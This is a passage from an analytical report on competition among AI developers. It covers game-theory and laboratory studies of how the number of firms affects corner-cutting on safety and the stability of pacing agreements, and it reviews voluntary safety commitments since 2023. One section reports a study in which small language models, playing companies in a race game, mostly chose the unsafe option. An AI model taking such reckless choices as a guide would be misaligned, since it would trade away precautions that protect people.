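Armstrong and colleagues found one exception. Adding teams can lower the risk when information is private and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

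Adding a team has two opposing effects on safety. It raises t, the capability below which teams cut corners, but it also makes the winner likely to be more capable, since the winner is the best of a larger group. The next table separates these effects.

| Teams | Teams cut corners below a capability of | Chance that the winner is below it | Risk of disaster if it is | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
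| 2 | 1.5 | 9% | 33% | 3% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 6% | 20% | 1.25% |
| 5 | 3 | 8% | 17% | 1.3% |
| 8 | 4.5 | 43% | 11% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 5.5 | 100% | 17% | 17% |

With two teams, there is a 9% chance that both are weak enough to cut corners. With five, many more teams would cut corners, but the chance that all of them would is slightly lower. The winner is also usually close to the capability threshold below which teams cut corners, and teams near it give up only a little safety. With ten teams, the threshold is above the highest possible capability, so every team cuts corners.

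In the exception, risk therefore falls until there are four teams and then rises. This dip disappears if capabilities are public. With the same µ and e, the risk is then about 10% with two teams, 22% with five and 38% with ten. Real developers are somewhere between the two cases, because they can test their rivals' released models but not the ones kept in-house.

### Teams that copy what works

Real companies may not calculate an equilibrium. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead uses evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy strategies that have earned more. In each of the race's many rounds, the teams share some sales revenue, and the first to finish the race wins a large prize. Safe teams pay for precautions. Unsafe teams skip them and move faster, for example 1.5 times as fast, but each risks a setback that wipes out its earnings.

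If the race is short, the prize matters far more than sales. With a speed advantage of 1.5, teams are better off as a group when all of them are safe, provided that the chance of a setback is above 33%. This threshold is the same for any number of teams. But safe strategies spread only if that chance is above 1 − 1/(1.5 × N × H), where N is the number of teams and H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. This second threshold is 78% with two teams, 88% with three, 94% with five and 98% with ten.

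The formula comes from comparing how safe and unsafe teams do in groups of every possible make-up. Safe teams win only if every team is safe, and then each gets 1/N of the prize. Otherwise the unsafe teams split the prize equally, so a single unsafe team gets all of it, two get half each, and so on. These shares add up to H. The more teams there are, the more likely it is that at least one is unsafe, which is a version of the unilateralist's curse.

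This model starts from quite different assumptions, but in it too, adding the first few rivals does most of the harm. Its results are worse for small fields, since even with two teams the incentive to be unsafe outweighs the incentive to be safe across a wide range of risks. The result for short races is the same whether a setback harms only the reckless team or the others too.

### Splitting a fixed pool of money

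With more firms, each may also spend less on safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) analyses firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI tends to arrive sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

They also found a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. This can be rational for each firm if holding back would only let a rival cause the same disaster. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it also makes AGI more dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size.

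The fixed pool is a reasonable assumption for chips over a year or two, because factories can't expand quickly. It is less reasonable for money, because investors might not have given OpenAI or Anthropic what they put into neolabs. New entrants therefore bring in some new money, and some of it could pay for safety work that wouldn't otherwise happen.

### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that more information usually makes a race more dangerous. In their model, a team that is even slightly ahead is certain to win, so two teams that learn they are nearly level have a strong reason to cut safety further to get ahead.

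Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax this assumption for two competitors and vary how "decisive" the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Learning a rival's capability can raise or lower the danger, because competitors who find they are far apart compete less, while those who find they are close cut safety more. Public information is more dangerous than private information only when the race is highly decisive.

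xAI's record training run didn't keep it near the top, which suggests that a slight lead in one respect is far from a guarantee of winning, and matters less in AI development than in the original model. If so, publishing test results may do less harm than Armstrong and colleagues feared, and could even help when one firm has a clear lead.

### People in a two-company race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and paired them as rival companies in a race like the one in the evolutionary model. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points in every round. If the rival chose Safe, for example, Unsafe earned 2.4 points and Safe earned 1.

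The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points but could then suffer a setback and lose everything. This risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs.

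Both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. People were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their appetite for risk in a separate gambling task didn't predict how they played. When the researchers then looked for other patterns, the clearest was that players responded to their rival's previous move. After a rival chose Unsafe, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model.

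The evidence that falling behind made people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step ahead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. But this result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it lost significance when the analysis excluded first-round choices. The pattern reversed after a player's own Unsafe move, when players who were ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. A new experiment designed to test the effect could settle the question.

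Every player had exactly one rival, so the experiment can't measure the effect of adding more. If people do match a rival's recklessness, though, having more rivals gives them more chances to see it. A firm with eight competitors is more likely than a firm with one to have recently seen a competitor release a model without proper testing.

### Language models in larger races

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) extended the same game to three, four and five companies, with language models as the players. The study used two small OpenAI models and ran ten races for each combination of model, maximum risk and number of companies, or 180 races and 6,120 decisions in total. The table shows how often each model chose Unsafe.

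| Companies | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Neither model became steadily more reckless as the number of companies grew, and the two models differed from each other much more than the group sizes did. Pham and colleagues don't treat the figures as a test of group size, because adding companies also lengthened the prompts and changed the payoffs. They also ran no matching races with two companies.

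Adding companies lowers each one's income because they all share four points of sales per round. A safe company also pays one point for its precautions. If every company is safe, each earns a third of a point per round in a field of three, nothing in a field of four, and loses a fifth of a point in a field of five. Even a steady rise in unsafe play could therefore have come from lower income instead of rivalry. Real firms also face more rivals and lower income together when the market grows more slowly than the number of competitors.

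The prompts had a far larger effect than the number of companies. In separate runs, describing a company's executive as very willing to take risks rather than very cautious raised the rate of unsafe play by about 51 percentage points for GPT-5-nano and 98 for GPT-5.4-nano. It's also unclear how well the players understood the game. When the researchers quizzed a different small model, Qwen2.5-7B, its answers were correct 97% of the time on the rules but only 22% of the time on how a move would change the state of the race. The experiment is therefore very weak evidence about real companies, in either direction.

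### How realistic the race is

The original model has a single prize, but so far several developers have been able to sell their AI systems at once. A company that loses its lead for a few months can regain it with its next release. A single prize makes more sense for the last stage of the race, if the first AGI could improve itself so quickly that nobody else ever caught up. Developers who believe this have a reason to race today, even if they are wrong.

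Each team also makes only one decision, whereas real firms release models every few months and can respond to what others do. Repeated play makes restraint possible under some conditions. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two tied firms both pause as long as their capabilities aren't too far above what is safe.

A lone developer might also be less careful than the model assumes. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the effect of competition on labs' speed from the effects of how heavily they discount the future and the risk they impose on others. A firm without rivals could still be impatient for profits, and most of the harm from a disaster would still fall on people outside it. Some risk would therefore remain without competition, whereas the original model puts it at zero.

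The model also assumes that all teams feel equal enmity toward one another. This simplification matters a lot because a count of firms doesn't show how hostile they are. With µ = 1, four teams with an enmity of 0.2 face a risk of 0% with no information, 50% with private information and 33% with public information. Two teams with an enmity of 1 face 50%, 67% and 67%, so two bitter rivals are more dangerous than four mild ones in all three cases. An American developer might mind losing to a Chinese developer more than to another American one, or might feel most strongly about the company that its founders used to work for.

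In the original model, only the winner can cause a disaster, which probably makes large fields look safer than they are. Suppose each firm's system has an independent 5% chance of causing one. The total risk is then about 10% with two firms, 23% with five and 40% with ten, even if competition doesn't lead any firm to lower its standards. This risk keeps rising substantially as the field grows, unlike the risks in the first table. Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that a race becomes more dangerous when the loser's precautions matter more, because losers tend to be weaker and cut more corners, and because each side can rely on the other's safety work.

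With private information, five teams were safer than two because the weak, reckless teams lost and did no harm. That exception probably disappears too if losing teams can cause harm.

Finally, every precaution in the model slows a firm down. In practice, some safety work makes a product better, since customers want an AI that follows instructions and doesn't delete their files. A firm would do that work even in a fierce race. The model applies better to precautions that delay a release or limit what a product can do, such as months of testing for rare but catastrophic behaviour. Competing firms are most likely to cut these precautions.

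### The case that more rivals make developers safer

Optimists about competition can argue that a firm gains less from winning in a crowded field. If the first firm to build AGI had several others close behind it, it would have to keep prices low and couldn't easily dominate anyone. Losing the race would then be less of a disaster.

In the model, enmity would fall as the number of teams rose. Suppose e = 1/n, so that enmity is 0.5 with two teams and 0.1 with ten. With µ = 1, going from two teams to ten leaves the risk at 0% with no information, lowers it from 56% to 52% with private information, and lowers it from 42% to 38% with public information. More rivals would then be slightly safer, but only because enmity fell in full proportion to their number. If enmity fell more slowly, adding rivals could still raise the risk. And if the first AGI gave its owner a permanent advantage, having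 more firms close behind might hardly reduce enmity.

Scrutiny may be a stronger argument for having more firms. With more firms, there are more employees who could report unsafe practices and more published tests to compare. Customers can also switch more easily if their supplier turns out to be careless, whereas a business with only one possible supplier of powerful AI can't do much.

The evolutionary model allows a rough test of this when the race is long and sales matter more than the final prize. Suppose the market in each round is worth six times what one team pays for precautions, unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, and nobody ever finds out who is unsafe. Under Han and colleagues' formula, a strategy of always being safe spreads only if the chance of a setback exceeds 48% with two teams and 99% with five. The threshold rises mainly because five teams split the same sales while each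 pays the full cost of being safe.

If customers have a 50% chance in each round of discovering the unsafe teams and refusing to buy from them, safety spreads in both fields even when the chance of a setback is zero. Scrutiny can therefore matter more than the number of rivals, at least if customers react that strongly. In the formula, customers catch either all the unsafe teams or none, and when they catch them, they take all their business to the safe teams. The 50% is also an assumption, and customers may find it very hard to tell which developer skipped a test.

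In a short race, detecting that a team is cutting safety makes almost no difference, because winning the prize makes up for a few rounds of lost sales. Customers are therefore least able to discipline developers when the developers think AGI is close. Competition for ordinary business might make chatbots safer for years but have little effect on the most important decision, which is whether to cut safety when AGI seems near.

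### Whether the lead matters more than the count

For the leader's own decisions, the size of its lead probably matters more than the number of rivals. This is clearest in the public-information case, where adding more teams changes nothing once the lead is fixed, because the leader needs to worry only about the runner-up. More teams raise the risk in that case only because they tend to shrink the lead. With µ = 1, the average lead is 1/3 with two teams, 1/6 with five and 1/11 with ten.

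For example, suppose that a full set of precautions delays a developer by six months and that enmity is 0.5. A leader that is three months ahead can take all of them without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. With a lead of one month, it takes only a third of them, and the chance of disaster is 67%. If enmity were 1, it would need a six-month lead to be fully safe.

By this standard, the field in late 2026 is already in a bad position, because OpenAI and Anthropic score about the same on public tests. In the model, two evenly matched firms take no precautions. Real firms are more careful, as OpenAI showed when it held back its Astra model for a time in August 2026 despite having close competitors. But the model suggests that two evenly matched firms could be more dangerous than eight with one clear leader.

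New firms also narrow the top firm's lead less than the formulas imply, because the model assumes that a new team is as likely as any other to be the best. Most real entrants start far behind, as Reflection did, so they raise the number of firms without changing the gap at the top. xAI's rapid rise put much more pressure on the leaders.

A large lead doesn't remove all the risk, because the firms behind also decide whether to deploy unsafe systems. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can deploy a risky technology before they know how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind isn't very capable, that state doesn't use the technology unless it catches up. But between bitter rivals, a larger gap can increase the risk. If a trailing firm's system could cause a disaster by itself, a wide lead might make the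 leader safer but its rivals more desperate.

A developer's lead is also harder to observe than the number of rivals. The leader can be cautious only if it knows it is ahead, and its rivals keep the strongest evidence private. A developer that is four months ahead on public tests may suspect that a competitor has a better unreleased model, and act as though it had no lead.

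## How the number of firms affects whether an agreement holds

A developer that can't tell how far ahead it is might still slow down if its rivals promised to do the same. But the promises might not last, because each firm could gain by breaking its own while the others kept theirs. Economists have studied the same problem in cartels, where competing firms agree to charge high prices and each is tempted to undercut the rest.

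### How patient the firms must be

*The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a 2003 report for the European Commission by Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, derives the standard result. Suppose n equal firms sell the same product and keep its price high. Together they earn a profit of π in each period, so each gets π/n. A firm that charges slightly less than the others takes all the customers and earns the whole π for one period. The others then cut their prices to cost, and no firm makes a profit again.

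The discount factor, δ, is the weight from 0 to 1 that a firm puts on next period's profit relative to this period's. A firm that keeps to the agreement earns π/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …), which adds up to π/(n(1 − δ)). A firm that cheats earns π. Keeping to the agreement therefore earns at least as much as cheating if 1/(n(1 − δ)) ≥ 1, which means δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The minimum discount factor needed to sustain an agreement is 0.50 for two firms, 0.67 for three, 0.83 for six and 0.90 for ten. If firms discount the future only because of interest, two firms can keep an agreement at any interest rate up to 100% per period, but ten can do so only up to 11%. Extra firms make an agreement harder to keep because each member has a smaller share of the future profit to lose, and a cheat has more rivals to take customers from.

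A period is the time it takes the other firms to notice a breach and respond. Suppose each firm has a monthly discount factor of 0.98, so that it values profit a year from now at 78% of the same profit today. If a period lasts T months, the condition becomes 0.98ᵀ ≥ 1 − 1/n. An agreement between two firms can then hold with a delay of up to 34 months. The limit is nine months with six firms and five months with ten. A larger group therefore needs more patient firms or faster detection.

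### How a pact to slow AI differs from a cartel

A pact to slow AI has the same basic structure. Every developer may prefer that all of them slow down rather than all race, but each would do better still by racing while the others slow down. Unless a law or contract makes the pact binding, only the other members can punish a breach.

But a developer that broke the pact probably wouldn't take every customer. If it earns a fraction x more than it would by complying, and nothing afterwards, the pact holds only if δ ≥ x/(1 + x). In the cartel, x is n − 1, which gives the usual formula. If a developer gained only 50% by cheating, the minimum δ would be 0.33 whether it had one rival or nine. This part of the argument against large groups therefore depends on how much more a developer can gain by cheating when it has more rivals.

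Members of a real pact would also be unequal. In Ivaldi and colleagues' model, a firm with a share s of the joint profit complies only if its discount factor is at least 1 − s. If two firms split the profit 95% to 5%, the smaller one therefore needs a discount factor of at least 0.95, compared with 0.9 for each of ten equal firms. In such a case, the smallest member's share matters more than the number of members.

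The largest difference between an AGI race and a cartel is that a single breach could end the race. The cartel formula relies on the threat of retaliation, but nobody can retaliate against a firm that has already won. Ivaldi and colleagues make a similar point about drastic innovations, which reduce both the value of future cooperation and the harm that rivals can do to a firm that cheats.

Suppose a firm that breaks the agreement has probability q of winning the race for good, after which it earns the whole π in every period. If it fails, the other firms retaliate and it earns nothing more. Cheating is then worth π + qδπ/(1 − δ), and the condition for the agreement to hold becomes δ ≥ (1 − 1/n)/(1 − q).

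A firm that complies has a 1/n share of the future, while a firm that cheats has a probability q of getting all of it. Once q reaches 1/n, no firm is patient enough to comply. A pact between two firms can survive any q below 50% if both are patient enough. With six firms the limit is 17%, and with ten it is 10%. Developers who think a few months of secret racing could decide everything would find even a small pact hard to keep.

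A firm whose rival suddenly releases a much better model may also be unable to tell whether the rival broke the pact or found a more efficient method. In one cartel model, a firm that loses its sales can't tell whether a rival undercut it or demand vanished. If demand vanishes in 25% of periods, the minimum discount factor for two firms rises from 0.50 to 0.67. At 50% or more, no agreement is possible. The firms also have to fight occasional price wars when nobody has cheated, because otherwise a firm could undercut its rival and blame the rival's lost sales on vanished demand.

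Growth makes an agreement easier to sustain. If the joint profit grows by 50% each period, the minimum discount factor for six firms falls from 0.83 to 0.56, because future profits are larger than present ones. AI revenue has been growing by more than 50% a year, which should help an agreement hold. But growing markets also attract new firms.

### Trust, compliance and the least cautious firm

Some effects of the number of firms don't depend on profits. If every firm has to trust every other, a pact among n firms depends on n(n − 1)/2 relationships. And if each firm independently complies with probability 0.95, the chance that all of them comply is 0.95ⁿ.

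| Firms | Pairs | Chance that all comply | Chance that at least one misjudges a harmful step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 90% | 29% |
| 3 | 3 | 86% | 40% |
| 6 | 15 | 74% | 65% |
| 10 | 45 | 60% | 82% |
| 20 | 190 | 36% | 97% |

The number of pairs matters less if the firms all trust the same inspector, since ten firms then need ten relationships instead of 45. Compliance is harder to improve. For a 90% chance that all ten firms comply, each must have about a 99% chance of complying. Lengthening the agreement has the same effect as adding firms. If each firm's 95% chance of complying applies to each year separately, a two-firm agreement is as likely to fail within three years as a six-firm agreement is within one.

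But real firms' decisions wouldn't be independent. If an event such as a rival government's announcement would lead either all of them or none of them to break the pact, adding members hardly changes the risk. If one breach makes others more likely, the chance that all comply may be higher than in the table, but a failure will involve more firms.

The last column of the table shows a problem that arises even among firms with good intentions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. Each member cares only about the common good and estimates the step's value independently, with some random error. If each member has probability p of mistaking a harmful step for a good one, the chance that at least one of N members does so is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Whether the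 step is taken therefore depends on the most optimistic member, however cautious the average member is.

In one example, a step's true value is −1, and the errors in people's estimates of that value follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone takes the harmful step 16% of the time, and at least one person in a group of four takes it about half the time.

One of their historical cases also involved a race. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium atoms could start a chain reaction that caused an enormous explosion. He assumed other scientists could discover this too, and at first he told nobody. When war broke out, he decided Germany was probably working on a bomb and told his colleagues, which led to the British atomic bomb project. He later left the American-led Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated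 the German threat.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should be more reluctant to act alone. In a version of the example where good and bad steps are equally common, if two people can take a step, each should do so only if they estimate its value to be above 0.54. With four people, the threshold rises to 1. A developer who thinks a risky release is slightly beneficial should therefore hesitate if several equally well-informed rivals have held back.

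The curse can also prevent agreements. If a pact needs every developer's signature, the developer that likes it least can block it, much as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution. Requiring fewer signatures makes a pact easier to start but leaves more firms outside it.

The model may not fit AI well. Developers probably make similar errors because they read the same research and hire from one another. This weakens the effect, while their commercial interest in going ahead strengthens it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online critique, notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede the historical record doesn't support their principle. People who acted against the majority have sometimes been right. The formula for N still holds for steps that really are harmful, but nobody can tell in advance which ones those are.

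### What happens in the laboratory

Economists have tested the effect of the number of firms by paying people to act as competing firms. In many of these experiments, each player decides how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. The group earns most if everyone limits production, but each player can earn more by producing a little extra.

*Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2001) reviewed earlier experiments and ran new ones with two, three, four and five firms under the same rules. Pairs restricted their output somewhat. Groups of three tended to produce about as much as they would if each firm maximised its own profit given the others' output. Groups of four or five never colluded and typically produced at least that much.

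Later work mostly supports this result. *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018) combined a meta-analysis with two new experiments on 368 people and found less collusion with three firms than with two, and less with four than with three. According to *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, another study found more collusion with four firms than with six. In one experiment that included managers, pairs colluded more often than groups of three, but among the managers the difference wasn't statistically significant.

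Oechssler, Roomets and Roth gave firms more time to collude by running markets for 1,200 periods. Pairs slowly became more collusive, but no group of four became permanently collusive.

In most of these experiments, a larger group also makes cheating more profitable, as in the cartel formula. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) removed this effect in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas* by keeping the payoffs for a lone cheat, a lone cooperator and a unanimous group the same for every group size, which also kept the minimum discount factor the same. Each participant played 21 games in groups of two, three, four, six or nine. Players could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment during a game, which lasted about a minute on average.

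Cooperation still fell steadily as groups grew, from 57% in pairs to 13% in groups of nine. Unanimous cooperation was common in pairs and developed in many groups of three, but was rare or absent in groups of four or more. Only pairs and groups of three improved with practice. Cooperation in the last seven games was 29 percentage points higher than in the first seven for pairs, and 45 points higher for groups of three.

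Martínez-Martínez and Normann explain this by players' doubts about one another. A player who cooperates while others defect loses money, and everyone else is less likely to cooperate in a larger group. Suppose a player thinks each of the others is equally likely to cooperate until somebody defects or to defect from the start. In the basic version of the game, cooperating then has the higher expected payoff only if the discount factor is at least 0.67 in a pair, 0.80 in a group of three, 0.89 in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of six. Under the usual condition, which assumes that everyone expects the agreement to hold, the minimum is 0.50 for every group size.

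Group size mattered less when the researchers raised the gain from cheating or the loss from being cheated, because even small groups then struggled to cooperate. Having fewer firms may therefore help less if the temptation to break an AI pact is very strong.

Cooperation also fell sharply in a version where players used a slider to choose how much to cooperate. A rule such as "train nothing larger than this" may therefore be easier to keep than a promise to go somewhat slower, although a single laboratory game is weak evidence for that.

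Unlike AI executives, these players had only minutes to decide, a few euros at stake and usually no way to talk to one another. *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012) compared markets with and without communication and found that talking raised profits for any number of firms, though the gain didn't rise or fall steadily with that number. The experiments with silent players therefore suggest that a group of four or more needs some way to reassure its members about one another. They don't show that four developers can't keep an agreement.

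### When two firms choose to pace themselves

None of these experiments includes a disaster that harms everyone, though the risk of one is the main reason to slow AI down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, includes such a disaster in a model with two firms. Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop AI, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). The level of capability that people know how to handle, called the safety threshold, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

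If the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster becomes possible, and the risk stays the same or rises as the firm gets further above it. A disaster ends both firms' profits forever. Until then, each firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, while its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate, β. Firms can pace themselves without risk by advancing exactly as fast as the threshold.

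Suppose α is 0.3 and β is 0.1, so a year of racing raises a firm's own profit by 35% and lowers its rival's by about 10%. Suppose also that the safety threshold rises at half of full speed and that the disaster rate is constant above it. The next table shows the outcomes for these invented figures. If the disaster rate instead rises with capability, the model uses a constant rate that would make racing equally valuable.

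| Disaster rate above the threshold | In the example | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | under 10% a year | racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | 10–15% a year | racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | over 15% a year | pacing only |

When the risk is low, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together. A firm that races alone earns at least as much as it would if both raced, so neither can be trusted to hold back.

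In the middle range, both firms would be better off pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to race. An agreement could help most here because it could lead each firm to expect the other to pace, and neither would then have a reason to break it. A simple threat can keep them to the agreement: if either firm departs from the agreed pace, both race from then on.

When the risk is high, racing is no longer stable, because a firm that is slightly ahead gains by slowing down even if its rival never does. A short period without risk is worth more to the firm than the progress it gives up.

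Faster safety progress makes pacing easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the two cutoffs fall from 10% and 15% to 4% and 6%. The firms then give up less growth by pacing, so a smaller risk is enough to make it worthwhile.

The cutoffs may seem alarmingly high, since firms in the example ignore a 9% annual risk of catastrophe. This is partly because the firms care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about harm to society would pace themselves more readily. If capabilities start far above the safety threshold, firms race even at risk levels where they would otherwise pace themselves, because waiting for safety to catch up takes too long.

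### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

In an extension of the model, firms see each other's capabilities only after a delay of L, when a new AI model is released to the public. A firm that breaks the agreement can race unseen during that delay and build a lead of L × (1 − g). With g at 0.5, a year of hidden racing gives it a lead worth six months of full-speed work. Its rival can then start racing too, but never closes the gap.

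The delay makes no difference when the risk is very low, because pacing fails anyway, or when the risk is high enough to make pacing worthwhile whatever the rival does. Between these extremes, pacing works only if the delay is short enough. For the invented figures, with firms that discount future profits at 25% a year, the formula in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives a longest tolerable delay of about eight months when the disaster rate is 10.5% a year and about three years when it is 12%. Transparency therefore matters most when pacing is only slightly better than racing.

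Fudenberg and Koh suggest that developers could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, follow their internal work. Both firms could benefit because each would find the other's promise easier to believe.

### What changes with more than two firms

The model has only two firms, so any conclusion about six or ten requires further assumptions. One natural assumption is that each extra rival reduces a firm's profit by as much as the first one does. In the example, a third firm would then halve the profit growth from racing together, and the lower cutoff would fall from 10% to 5%. Pacing would become easier to sustain because the firms would have less to gain from a crowded race.

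If a third firm took a share of the same market and left the growth of profits unchanged, the lower cutoff would stay at 10%. The cartel formula gives a different result because it assumes that a firm that cheats always takes all the profits, including what the extra firms would have earned.

A third firm also has less encouraging effects. There is more to monitor, because any of the three could be hiding progress. A leader's pause reduces the risk only until the runner-up catches up, and in a larger field the runner-up is likely to be closer. In the middle range, pacing depends on each firm expecting all the others to pace. In laboratory experiments, groups of four or more mostly failed to cooperate in this way, even when cooperation was sustainable in theory. A larger field therefore probably makes pacing harder, mainly because firms trust each other less and not necessarily because racing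 becomes more advantageous.

### When the leaders can agree without everyone else

A pause doesn't need every developer to join, because firms far enough behind can keep working without overtaking the participants before it ends. The relevant gap is the time a firm outside the pause would need to reach the leaders' current level.

Suppose firms A and B are tied for the lead. At their present pace, C would reach A and B's current level in four months, D in seven and E in 12. The table shows which firms must join a pause of a given length to prevent any outsider from overtaking the members. The last two columns use the cartel condition and the 95% compliance rate.

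| Length of pause | Who must join | Minimum discount factor | Chance that all comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | A and B | 0.50 | 90% |
| 6 months | A, B and C | 0.67 | 86% |
| 9 months | A, B, C and D | 0.75 | 81% |
| 15 months | all five | 0.80 | 77% |

A short pause is easier to arrange partly because fewer firms need to join. The number of firms that matters depends on what the agreement requires, and dozens of neolabs that are years behind don't affect a six-month pause. If the closest firms outside the agreement are between four months and a year behind, as most estimates suggest, the leaders could pause by themselves for a few months but not for two years.

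The pause also shrinks the leaders' lead. If A, B and C stop for six months and D doesn't, D will be one month behind them instead of seven. Leaders with so small a lead have a strong incentive to cut back on safety as soon as they restart. To stay at least three months ahead of D, they can stop for only four months, unless D joins too.

A pause could also change the outsiders' speed. Outsiders that learn by distilling the leaders' models would slow down because they would have no new models to copy. But if the leaders needed less computing power during the pause, the owners of the spare chips might rent them to D and E, and researchers who disliked the pause might join those firms. If D worked twice as fast as before, it would catch up in three and a half months instead of seven. The members would then have to bring D into the agreement or end the pause early.

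Even the possibility of a newcomer weakens the agreement. Ivaldi and colleagues consider two firms that face some chance each period of a newcomer wiping out that period's profits. Each firm then has less to lose from breaking the agreement, because a newcomer might wipe out its future profits anyway. A 20% chance raises the minimum discount factor needed to sustain the agreement from 0.50 to 0.56. A 50% chance raises it to 0.67, the same as for three firms with no threat of a newcomer.

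## What developers have agreed to so far

Leading AI developers have signed several safety agreements since 2023, but none requires a firm to slow down when its rivals do. Most of the promises concern a firm's own conduct, such as testing its models before release, so a firm can keep them without trusting its competitors. Developers only began to seriously discuss a joint slowdown in 2026. By early December, some had delayed models or let in outside evaluators, but they hadn't agreed on a common pace.

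### Five agreements since 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to test models before release, share information about risks, and protect the trained parameters of unreleased models from theft. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, made similar promises that September, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*. Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen.

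The Frontier Model Forum is the only one of the five agreements that developers set up themselves. Its four founders admitted Amazon and Meta in May 2024, and in March 2025 the members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments came out of a May 2024 summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. Each signatory promised to publish thresholds at which the risks from its models would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. This is the closest developers have come to a shared promise to stop, but each company sets its own thresholds, and no company has to stop because another has.

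In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the code to show that they comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The newest agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. The six signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting with Trump but didn't sign, and it's unclear whether anyone asked them to.

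| Agreement | Who was asked | Who signed | Notable absences | Main promise | Binding? | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | 7 firms at first | 7, later 16 | xAI, Chinese developers | test models and protect them from theft | no | about half, on public evidence |
| Frontier Model Forum (2023) | founders chose each other | 4, then 6 by 2024 | xAI, Chinese developers | share research and warnings | no | broadly |
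| Seoul commitments (2024) | firms invited by two governments | 16, later 20 | DeepSeek, Alibaba | publish risk thresholds, and stop if risks exceed them | no | 12 had published a policy by the end of 2025 |
| EU code of practice (2025) | any provider of general-purpose models | 26, plus xAI for one chapter | Meta, Chinese developers | assess and reduce serious risks | the underlying duties are | unclear |
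| White House Accord (2026) | unclear | 6 | Microsoft, Amazon, Chinese developers, neolabs | internal controls and outside audits | no | too early to tell |

The six companies that signed the newest agreement include all five developers that have probably trained a model above 1e26 FLOP. The sixth, Nvidia, sells chips to most of them. But only five of the 14 developers that say they want to build AGI or something beyond it have signed.

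Longer lists can include firms that are no longer competing. The 20 Seoul signatories included far fewer than 20 serious rivals. For example, Inflection had already left the frontier, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi was falling behind.

### How well firms kept their promises

The 2023 commitments have been checked most thoroughly. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), scored the 16 companies on what they had disclosed. The average was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average for protecting models from theft was only 17%, but companies have good reasons not to publish security details, so some of the low scores may reflect secrecy rather than neglect.

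The 12 safety policies that followed the Seoul summit show that a voluntary promise can change what companies do, at least when the task is to publish a document by a known date. Outsiders can't easily check the more important promise, to stop if risks become intolerable, because a company that never stops may have either kept its risks low or set its thresholds too high.

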